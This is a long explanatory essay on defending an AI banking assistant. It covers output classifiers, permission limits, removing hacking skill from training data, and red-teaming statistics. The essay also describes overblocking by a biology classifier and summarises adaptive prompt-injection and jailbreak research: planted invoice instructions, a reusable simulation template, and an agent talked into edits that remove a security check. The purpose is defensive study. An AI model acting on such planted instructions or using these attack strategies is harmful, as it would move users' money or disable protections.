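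When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked nearly all biology questions and passed them to the less capable Opus 5, because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic admitted that these safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", but argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

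The classifier wrongly blocked biology students, healthcare workers with clinical questions, and people who wanted to understand their symptoms or laboratory results. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85 per cent less often, so Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the questions that the original classifier had diverted.

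Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests but gives no figures, so readers can't tell how much the change reduced protection. Fable 5 still does not answer questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which makes it unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic also still blocks some questions that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin. The improvement came largely from better describing the boundary between allowed and blocked questions, which a developer can't do just by changing a threshold.

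If the bank's filter blocked too much, it would undo the benefit of the features that let customers check the assistant. Suppose the bank stops a payment as possible fraud and the customer asks why. The explanation has to mention what fraud looks like, so a strict filter may block it. The customer then loses the explanation when they most need to check the bank's decision. If this happens often, customers will learn that a blocked answer is weak evidence that they did anything risky, and may ignore the blocks that matter.

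Strict filtering can also weaken the monitoring that AISI recommends, by making attackers harder to find. Honest customers who get blocked will usually reword the question and try again, as an attacker would. Suppose the bank has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are attackers, and investigates anyone with three blocks in a week. If 0.01 per cent of honest customers reach that number, staff will investigate about ten honest people along with the ten attackers. If a stricter filter raises the share to 1 per cent, they will have to find the same ten attackers among about 1,000 honest people.

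### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent can also do harm with text that looks ordinary. A request to the bank's software to transfer £450 to a builder reads the same whether the instruction came from the customer or from a forged invoice. No filter threshold can separate the two cases, because they differ only in the source of the instruction.

Filters built for conversation can also mistake ordinary actions for attacks. *Parallax* (2026) describes a test of 50 legitimate actions by a software agent, such as saving files and sending emails. The strictest setting blocked 18 of them. In 14 of those cases, a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection in text had marked a normal action as an attack with complete confidence. The default setting sent such actions to a second check that considered the context, and blocked none of the 50. With a sample this small, the default setting's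 actual false positive rate could still be as high as 6 per cent.

Permissions don't depend on judging text. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends giving an agent only the access it needs for its task (least privilege) and deciding in advance who owns the agent, who approves its access and who can stop it. *LLM Censorship* similarly proposes that the system separate trusted users and sources from untrusted ones and restrict what the untrusted ones can affect. For example, once the bank's assistant has read an invoice, the payment software could block it from adding a new payee for the rest of that conversation.

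The average loss from one attack is roughly

*P* × *D*,

where *P* is the chance that the attack gets past the filter and *D* is the damage it can then do. A filter reduces *P*, but an attacker can make up for this by trying again. Permissions reduce *D*, and repetition doesn't change that if the limit covers the total. If the assistant can move at most £100 a day without the customer's confirmation, no wording will get it to move £5,000. A limit on each transfer wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could combine fifty small transfers just as a mosaic prompt combines harmless answers.

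Permissions have drawbacks too. A customer paying a new builder has to confirm the payment separately, and customers who have to confirm everything may stop reading the confirmations. The bank should therefore require confirmation only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. Permissions also don't prevent harmful advice, since the assistant can explain how to launder money without touching an account.

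### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can make harmful advice less useful by leaving dangerous material out of the model's training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the simulated tasks the model practised on, while trying to preserve its general programming skill.

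Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model could still do most of the tasks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the cuts reversed about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

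This is a modest reduction, probably because finding a flaw in a program uses many of the same skills as fixing one. Removal may work better for knowledge that a model can't easily infer from other things it knows, such as a particular laboratory procedure. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing a model that could do more hacking than those already available, and it had measured DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash at 85.7 per cent on the same test.

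Leaving material out of the training data is especially relevant to open-weight models. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can switch off its output filter, and Moonshot can't recall downloaded copies. Restoring the missing knowledge is harder than removing a filter, although a skilled user could do it by training the model on the material Moonshot left out. The omission also affects honest users, because a company testing its own software for flaws needs the same skills as someone trying to break in and steal from it.

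| Safeguard | Someone asks how to launder money | An invoice plants a transfer | Main cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter output filter | Blocks more answers | Little effect if the transfer looks ordinary | More blocked answers |
| Limited permissions | No effect | Caps the loss | More confirmations |
| Removing training material | Makes the answers less useful | No effect | Worse help with related subjects |

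The bank controls its assistant's permissions, but it doesn't control the training material unless it trains its own model. It should set the permissions first, as if the filter didn't exist, and then choose the filter's threshold based on the harmful answers that permissions can't prevent. The bank can then make the filter less strict, because the filter no longer has to protect customers' money by itself.

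## What one round of red teaming can show

After the bank has limited what its assistant can do and filtered what it writes, someone still has to test whether these safeguards work. In red teaming, testers do this by playing a particular adversary. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which in the 1960s called the side that played the Soviet Union the red team.

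Several other kinds of testing overlap with red teaming. In a benchmark, every model gets the same fixed questions, so the scores are comparable, but testers can't follow up a near miss. Penetration testers look for technical faults in an agreed part of a computer system, such as the bank's login server, whereas a red team starts from what an adversary wants and looks for any route to it. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report faults, but the bank may never learn how hard they tried or what they ignored. Red teaming can also be run as a bounty programme, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Monitoring means looking for attacks in real use, when customers are already exposed.

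A red team should attack the whole product. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the aim as going beyond testing a model to imitate real attacks on complete systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on faults in models. A test of the language model alone could easily have missed the payment-reference attack at Positive Security's bank.

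### One round at the bank

The round begins with a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. Suppose the attacker is a thief who can send customers small payments and email them invoices, but can't log in to their accounts. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the bank assumes the thief knows which model and filters it uses. The bank needs a separate threat model for a dishonest customer who wants other people's records, because that attacker can talk to the assistant directly.

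The team then turns the thief's aim into targets it can check. One target might be a transfer to a payee the customer never named, ready for the customer to confirm. Another might be a link to a fake login page. Feffer and colleagues suggest questions to settle at this stage, including which version and safeguards the team will test and how much risk is acceptable. If the bank decides how much risk is acceptable only after seeing the results, it will be tempted to accept whatever the team found.

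The attacks take place on a copy of the system with invented customers. A human tester might write an invoice, watch what the assistant does with it and change the wording. Software can try far more variations. *garak* (2024) describes Garak, which works like a network scanner. Its probes send prompts to the system, and its detectors analyse the replies. *PyRIT* (2024) describes Microsoft's toolkit for building attacks and reports that the company's red team had used it in more than 100 operations. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) recommends Garak for broad scans and PyRIT for scripted attacks that run over several turns. It also advises buyers to check that a tool can reach the real application and plant instructions in documents and tool results. A scan that only sends prompts through the bank's chat box would not test instructions placed in a payment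 description.

Grading is easiest when software can check what the assistant did. For the transfer target, a program can compare the prepared transfers with the customer's request. It is harder to judge whether a reply would mislead a customer, and testers often leave this to another language model. Such graders make mistakes, which matter a lot when real successes are rare. If a grader wrongly marks 0.5 per cent of failed attempts as successes, 3,000 failures will produce about 15 false alarms. People can check those 15 by hand, but they may never find a success that the grader missed.

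The team then ranks its findings by how much harm they could do and how easily an attacker could repeat them. A fake login page that anyone can place in a customer's app for two cents is more urgent than a rude poem that took a tester all afternoon to produce. In its report, the team should give developers enough detail to reproduce each attack and state who is responsible for fixing it.

After the fix, the team has to repeat the attack enough times to judge whether the fix worked or the attack just failed by chance. If the original attack worked one time in five, it would fail ten times in a row against an unrepaired system about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). It takes 14 repeats to bring that below 5 per cent. The team should also try new wordings, since the developers may have blocked only the old one, and check that the assistant can still read legitimate invoices.

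### When every attempt fails

Suppose the team makes 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1 per cent.

The bank can be fairly confident that the success rate is no higher than one in a thousand, but it can't exclude a rate close to that. At one in a thousand, 1,000 further attempts would succeed at least once with probability

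1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 failed attempts.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, but real testers' attempts rarely are. If 30 testers each have one idea and reword it 100 times, the 3,000 failed attempts may contain little more information than 30 would. The upper bound for 30 independent failed attempts is 9.5 per cent, almost a hundred times the bound for 3,000. Automated attackers have the same problem. As He and colleagues found, two leading methods tended to rephrase one successful strategy over and over.

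Real attackers also learn from their failures and copy each other's successes. Suppose one wording would get past the assistant half the time, but nobody has found it yet. Every attempt fails until someone finds it. If that person posts it online, about 500 of the next 1,000 attempts could succeed. The earlier failures measured how well the testers searched and gave no estimate of how often attacks would succeed once someone found the wording.

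### Anthropic's falling count

The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's comparison of its old pair of classifiers (13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries) with the exchange classifier (2 in 226,000). If such discoveries occur independently at a constant rate, the counts give these 95 per cent intervals:

| Design | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
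| Exchange classifier | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |

The intervals largely overlap, but that alone doesn't rule out a difference, so the counts need a direct test. If the exchange classifier had the same rate as the old design, it would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's final system, with 1 vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the equivalent is about 15 per cent. The counts alone therefore don't establish that either new design is better than the old one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halved rate, Anthropic would have needed roughly 2.4 million queries against each design.

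The tests also used different models. The old classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work suggested that a system's resistance depends mainly on its classifiers. For the later systems, Anthropic also changed the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes may have made attackers more effective, in which case the counts understate how good the later systems were.

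The number of queries is hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5 per cent of them refused, to leave out people using the programme for other purposes. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, so it can push more users over that limit. Their queries are then added to the count, which lowers the apparent rate of vulnerabilities even if the classifier stops no additional attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against this kind of comparison between numbers that look alike but measure different things. There are still good technical reasons to prefer the exchange classifier, but the red-team counts add only weak support.

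### Static and adaptive attacks

A defence can also do well in a static test because the attacks are old. He et al. point out that researchers use "adaptive" both for an attacker who knows how the defence works and for one who keeps revising an attack after seeing the results. A serious attacker may be adaptive in both senses.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences this way. In the original evaluations, attack success rates against most of them were near zero. For the tests on agents, one language model proposed attacks, a second scored how close each came to succeeding, and the best attempts became the starting point for new ones, up to 800 queries per task. The results below are for two of the protected models. The static attack used one standard template from AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents.

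| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive (%) | GPT-5 Mini, static (%) | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

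Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. The next four are classifiers that look for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. In that case, the instructions for those actions must have come from the outside material.

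The flaw in the static test is clearest with GPT-5 Mini. The old template never worked on this model, even without a defence, so any defence added to it would have shown an attack success rate of zero. The adaptive attack succeeded on 75 per cent of the tasks when the model had no defence.

The other five defences did no better. Static attacks reportedly succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Attacks on two jailbreak defences succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers. StruQ failed in every case tested, and so did Data Sentinel, which tests whether incoming text distracts a model from repeating a secret key.

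Some defences did help, though. Spotlighting, which is based on prompts, cut the adaptive attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences made the models no more robust, which is nearly true for Gemini but not for GPT-5 Mini. They expect that an attacker with a larger budget would overcome Spotlighting there too. The classifiers can also stop less skilled attackers, but they make the model much less useful. With Protect AI or PIGuard, the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed fell from 74 to 39 per cent.

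The attackers had advantages that a thief might lack, such as seeing a classifier's confidence score when attacking it. A thief who sends a customer one payment gets no such feedback, but could open an account at the same bank and practise by sending payments to it until one worked. The attackers' median successful search needed only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack was bound to fail against most of them. These designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can plan. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts and classifiers, but not against relying on the permission limits that the bank enforces in its payment software.

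As a group, people did even better than the automated search. More than 500 entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. This comparison favours the humans because it sets up to 500 people against a single run of the search. If each of 50 people had a 10 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 99.5 per cent of the time. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

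In the contest, 9.3 per cent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent succeeded with it. The filter is unlikely to have made the attacks easier. The contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so participants had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of an attack that already worked, and different people put different amounts of effort into the two challenges.

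### Public competitions

In larger contests, the result depends heavily on what the organisers count. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with $171,800 in prizes that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, which is about 3% of the total, but every model failed at least once in every scenario it faced.

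Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4 per cent per attempt. Zou and colleagues report 12.7 per cent, probably because they divide by user sessions, and one session can include many attempts. By their measure, attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to the agent. This gives the bank a reason to spend more of the round on invoices and payment descriptions than on the chat box.

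A later Gray Swan contest also required attackers to hide what they had done, for example by having the agent give the user a normal-looking summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The few attacks that succeeded against Claude still covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, so an agent that resists nearly all attempts can still be vulnerable in about a third of the scenarios tested.

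The contest also gives direct evidence that attempts are not independent. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models with only small changes. A single participant supplied every version of it. For some models, successes rose sharply when participants found a reusable template. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, so an attacker who has broken into one bank's assistant may find it easier to break into another's.

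Dziemian and colleagues caution against reading these rates as the risk in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker usually has to guess both, but may be able to continue the attack over several turns, which the contest did not allow.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. The attacks run in simulated environments, which Gray Swan monitors and tests for escape routes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that clever participants in the first contest, in 2024, could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models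 within about a day. AI companies have since made their models much harder to break, but attacking agents also takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. If the next contest produces fewer successful attacks, the organisers will have to work out how much of the fall is due to better models and how much to a shortage of good attackers.

### Security theatre

Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises, mostly at AI companies, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, who should do it or what testers should report. So a bank could truthfully advertise that experts had red-teamed its assistant after two people spent half an hour asking it rude questions. The paper argues that red teaming comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them, when companies and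 officials present it as an answer to every risk.

The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. Some paid testers with little time kept returning to subjects where the model failed easily and left harder ones unexplored. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process". Their evidence dates from 2024 or earlier and covers only what companies had disclosed, so the companies may have done more in private.

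Red teaming is still worth doing, because in each of these cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Much of the criticism concerns how organisations run and report the exercise, which they can change. Feffer and colleagues want reports to state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings and what other tests it ran.

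In the bank's case, a useful report would record that four testers spent three weeks attacking a named version of the system through invoices and payment descriptions, that they knew how the filter worked, and that they did not test voice calls. A customer or regulator could then see that the exercise provides no evidence about voice calls. The report would also list the serious findings, the fixes and the retest results. The bank can delay publishing the details of an attack until it has fixed the fault, but that is no reason to conceal the scope of the test or the hours spent on it.

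Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The bank's own staff may hesitate to recommend stopping a product their managers want to launch, while outside testers can recommend it but can't enforce it. The bank could partly solve this by agreeing in advance that certain findings, such as any unrequested transfer that reaches the customer's confirmation screen, will delay the launch, and by giving the full report to its regulator. Another firm could do the retest, so that the people who made the repair don't also decide whether it worked.

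## Red teaming repeated over time

A red-team report describes the assistant as it was during the test. Suppose the bank's testers found nothing serious in March. By June, the AI company may have replaced the model, the bank may have let the assistant read customers' emails, and someone may have published a new kind of attack. Any of these changes can give attackers a way to reach customers' money that the testers had no chance to try.

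A newer model is not necessarily safer. In its first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, AISI found that models' scores on a standard test of ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Upgrading the model can even make a system easier to attack if its safeguards stay the same. For example, a stronger model may understand an encoded request that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

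Attacks also get cheaper while the assistant stays the same. If an attack costs £3,000 to develop and brings in £2,000, a thief has no reason to attack. Once better tools cut the cost to £500, the same assistant is worth attacking. The research nonprofit FAR.AI found that the parts of some working jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

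### Which change calls for which test

The bank doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. A damaging injection needs a source of outside text and an action for that text to trigger, so *s* sources and *a* risky actions give *s* × *a* routes to test. If the assistant reads payment descriptions, invoices and merchants' names, and can prepare a transfer, add a payee, show a link or save a note, there are 12 routes. Letting it read emails adds four, and the testers can start with those, but a new model could behave differently on all 16 routes.

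| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version | All saved attacks, a new adaptive search on every route, and ordinary customer tasks |
| New source of text, such as email | Instructions planted in that source, against every action |
| New tool, such as foreign transfers | Every source against that tool, and the tool's permission limits |
| Memory switched on | Attacks spread over several sessions |
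| New system prompt or filter threshold | Saved attacks, and harmless questions that the assistant might now refuse |
| New attack published | That attack and reworded versions of it |
| Nothing for six months | A new search with current tools and different testers |

If the AI company hosts the model, it may change the model or its safeguards without the bank noticing. The bank should ask for a contract term that requires notice of such changes. It can also run its saved attacks every night and investigate if the results suddenly change.

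### Testing by calendar, by change or continuously

Suppose a weakness appears on a random day, the bank tests every *T* days, and each test has a probability *d* of finding the weakness. It then stays undiscovered for an average of

*T* × (1/*d* − ½) days.

If *d* is one half, quarterly tests leave the weakness open for about 137 days and nightly tests for a day and a half. But the formula assumes that each test is a fresh chance to find the weakness. A program that sends the same 500 saved attacks every night doesn't meet this assumption. If only a new kind of attack would expose the weakness, *d* is zero, and running the saved attacks more often won't find it.

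Testing on a fixed schedule is easy to plan and audit, but a change made the day after a test can go unexamined for months. Testing after each change avoids that delay but misses new attacks on an assistant that hasn't changed. Continuous testing can cover both cases if it includes a search for new attacks, although people can't read all the results and have to rely on automatic graders. The bank would do best to run saved attacks nightly, search for new ones before releasing any important change, and bring in human testers about twice a year.

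### How developers attack and repair their own systems

Microsoft's paper on red teaming 100 products recommends "break-fix" cycles. A team attacks the system, developers fix what it finds, and the team attacks again until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 language models. The paper says that no number of rounds makes a system unbreakable, and that the goal is to make attacks require more resources. Microsoft has since added outside help. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with the company that includes testing safeguards.

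Google DeepMind's 2025 report on defending Gemini against indirect prompt injection describes a set of adaptive attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions of the model. Keeping the old versions lets testers compare how different models respond to the same attack. If today's attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time against last year's model and 20 per cent against this year's, the new model resists it better. If the two figures came from different attacks, the drop could just mean that the second attack was weaker. Google DeepMind also helped sponsor Gray Swan's October 2026 contest, which gave outsiders a reason to look for attacks that the company's own tools miss.

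OpenAI has published more about its cycle than either of the other two companies. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about a browser whose agent reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train an automated attacker against this agent. When the attacker finds a new technique, OpenAI retrains the agent on it, focusing on attacks the agent currently fails to resist, according to a statement quoted by ITPro. OpenAI doesn't expect the cycle to end. Fortune (2025) reported that the company compared prompt injection to scams and thought a complete solution unlikely.

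In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a stronger attacker called GPT-Red. It sends a prompt, reads the response, and builds on the attacks that work while dropping the rest, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 and found that its earlier models were "highly vulnerable" to it. Those models had been through earlier rounds of OpenAI's testing, so a better attacker alone made the old results out of date.

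OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes two kinds of test run on GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. Regression tests repeat jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they still fail, and new rounds use OpenAI's latest automated attackers. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but it was measured on OpenAI's own tests, and a newly invented attack might succeed much more often than 8.5 per cent of the time.

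### Harder to break, but still breakable

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which gives some idea of how much these repairs achieve. For one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that extracted forbidden answers about biology. For another, released six months later, finding a jailbreak took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

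These are only two systems, and biology is one of the best-defended subjects. AISI's Xander Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that a jailbreak for biology took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences.

Experts could still jailbreak models within hours in 2026. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. AISI later found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards, often within hours. The experts' tools and knowledge had improved, so these results don't prove that defences had stopped improving.

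The time to a first break also overstates the protection if attackers share jailbreaks. If 1,000 people copy a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop, the search time averages about 25 seconds per person. A longer search is therefore most useful when the developer can notice the attack and fix the weakness before many people have copied it.

FAR.AI measures the same thing in money. In July 2026 it attacked four models with a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimated cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

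AISI's success against GPT-5.6 shows how much such a price depends on the attacker. A few hours of an expert's time would normally cost far less than $14,000. FAR.AI acknowledges that its headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and that for some models expert knowledge multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The prices are good for comparing models under the same automated attack, but the bank shouldn't treat them as an estimate of what a skilled thief would have to pay.

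### When more attacks don't make a safer agent

Retraining an agent on a collection of successful attacks teaches it most about the kinds of attack in that collection. He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection makes the agent safer. They compared two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both train a language model to write injections by rewarding it for each one that hijacks the target.

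Both tools attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked it on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the agent on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. They counted the tasks hijacked by the most successful attack.

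The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked on 19 of 40 hard tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second way of retraining, in which the agent imitates its own correct actions. The last column below shows results for a third attacking tool, which they built.

| Model and retraining method | Tasks hijacked, RL-Hammer | Tasks hijacked, PISmith | Tasks hijacked, PIPETTE's attacker |
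|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 19 and 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of results were independent. The experiment is weak evidence that a larger collection does harm. It better supports the more modest claim that breaking twice as many practice tasks doesn't guarantee a safer agent.

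He and colleagues think the tools kept repeating the same attacks. Once a tool finds that an agent will obey a planted instruction if the text first claims that the user's task is finished, it can keep earning the reward by rewording that attack. Both tools have features to encourage variety, but these measure differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had already seen their tool satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant sentences. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a company says it has tested against thousands of successful attacks, they may all be variations of a few.

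PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards new strategies instead of new words. One language model describes how each successful attack works. The system then condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of up to 32 basic strategies, and another model judges how fully the dictionary explains each new attack. This gives a score *E* from 0 (a completely new strategy) to 1 (a familiar one). The extra reward is

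success × (1 − *E*),

where success is 1 if the attack hijacked the agent and 0 if it failed. A successful attack that the dictionary explains almost completely, with *E* = 0.9, earns 0.1. A successful attack with *E* = 0.2 earns 0.8. Strange text that hijacks nothing earns zero, however original it is. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old strategies in it, so the attacker can't earn the reward by going back to one it used earlier.

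Agents trained on this more varied collection resisted the new attacks best in all four comparisons. The collection's size may also have helped, because PIPETTE's attacker collected the most attacks (8,299 against Qwen3-4B).

Retraining can also make an agent less useful. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent completed only 15 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 40 per cent. PIPETTE tries to prevent this by training the agent to ask two questions before it acts: whether the outside text is trying to redirect it, and whether the planned action serves the user's request. It also gives feedback on each token by comparing

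log [ P(token | told to ignore the attack) / P(token | told to obey it) ].

If a token has a probability of 0.6 when the agent is told to ignore the planted text and 0.1 when it is told to obey it, the result is log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8, and training makes that token more likely. The agent can thus learn which part of its response was wrong, which it couldn't learn from a single score for the whole task. With this training, all four models tested completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

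The full system also resisted adaptive attacks well. The table shows the share of 40 tasks that two search methods hijacked, revising each attack up to about 250 times.

| Model | Before PIPETTE (%) | After PIPETTE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7.5 and 17.5 | 0 and 2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40 and 70 | 2.5 and 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50 and 92.5 | 5 and 10 |

Attack success rates of 0 to 10 per cent are impressive because the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected model. But with only 40 tasks, a result of 10 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 24 per cent. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. A thief with a stronger model and knowledge of the defence might do much better. The largest protected model had 27 billion parameters, so the results may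 not carry over to the leading commercial models.

He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and retraining. They note that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the retrained agent. If the bank retrained its assistant, it would need to start a new search for weaknesses in the new version.

### Agents that look for weaknesses in other agents

A saved attack can stop working because the weakness is gone or because the attack's wording no longer suits the updated system. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) address this by having an AI agent record both the text of each attack and why it works. The agent writes down a hypothesis, including what would disprove it, before designing an attack to test it. In one case, it found that a coding agent would make a series of edits that each looked routine but together removed a security check.

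The system accepts an explanation only after at least three confirmations, one of which must have caused real harm in the test environment. It also requires

(confirmations + 1) / (tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

Three confirmations in four tests give a score of 0.67 and pass, while three in five give 0.57 and fail. This makes a lucky success less likely to enter the collection.

Mao and colleagues ran the search against Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, using three Chinese models to power them. In about 1,200 attempts, the search found 117 weaknesses in eight families. The researchers then allowed one attack on each of a set of new tasks. On average, 47.0 per cent of these attacks succeeded, compared with 32.8 per cent for the best rival search method.

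The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Its search used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while its rivals used Qwen-3.7-Max, so part of its lead may come from stronger models. By the same average, attacks that the benchmarks' makers had already published succeeded about 37 per cent of the time, more often than the attacks found by any rival search. Using these published attacks requires no search, and the new method beat them by about 10 percentage points.

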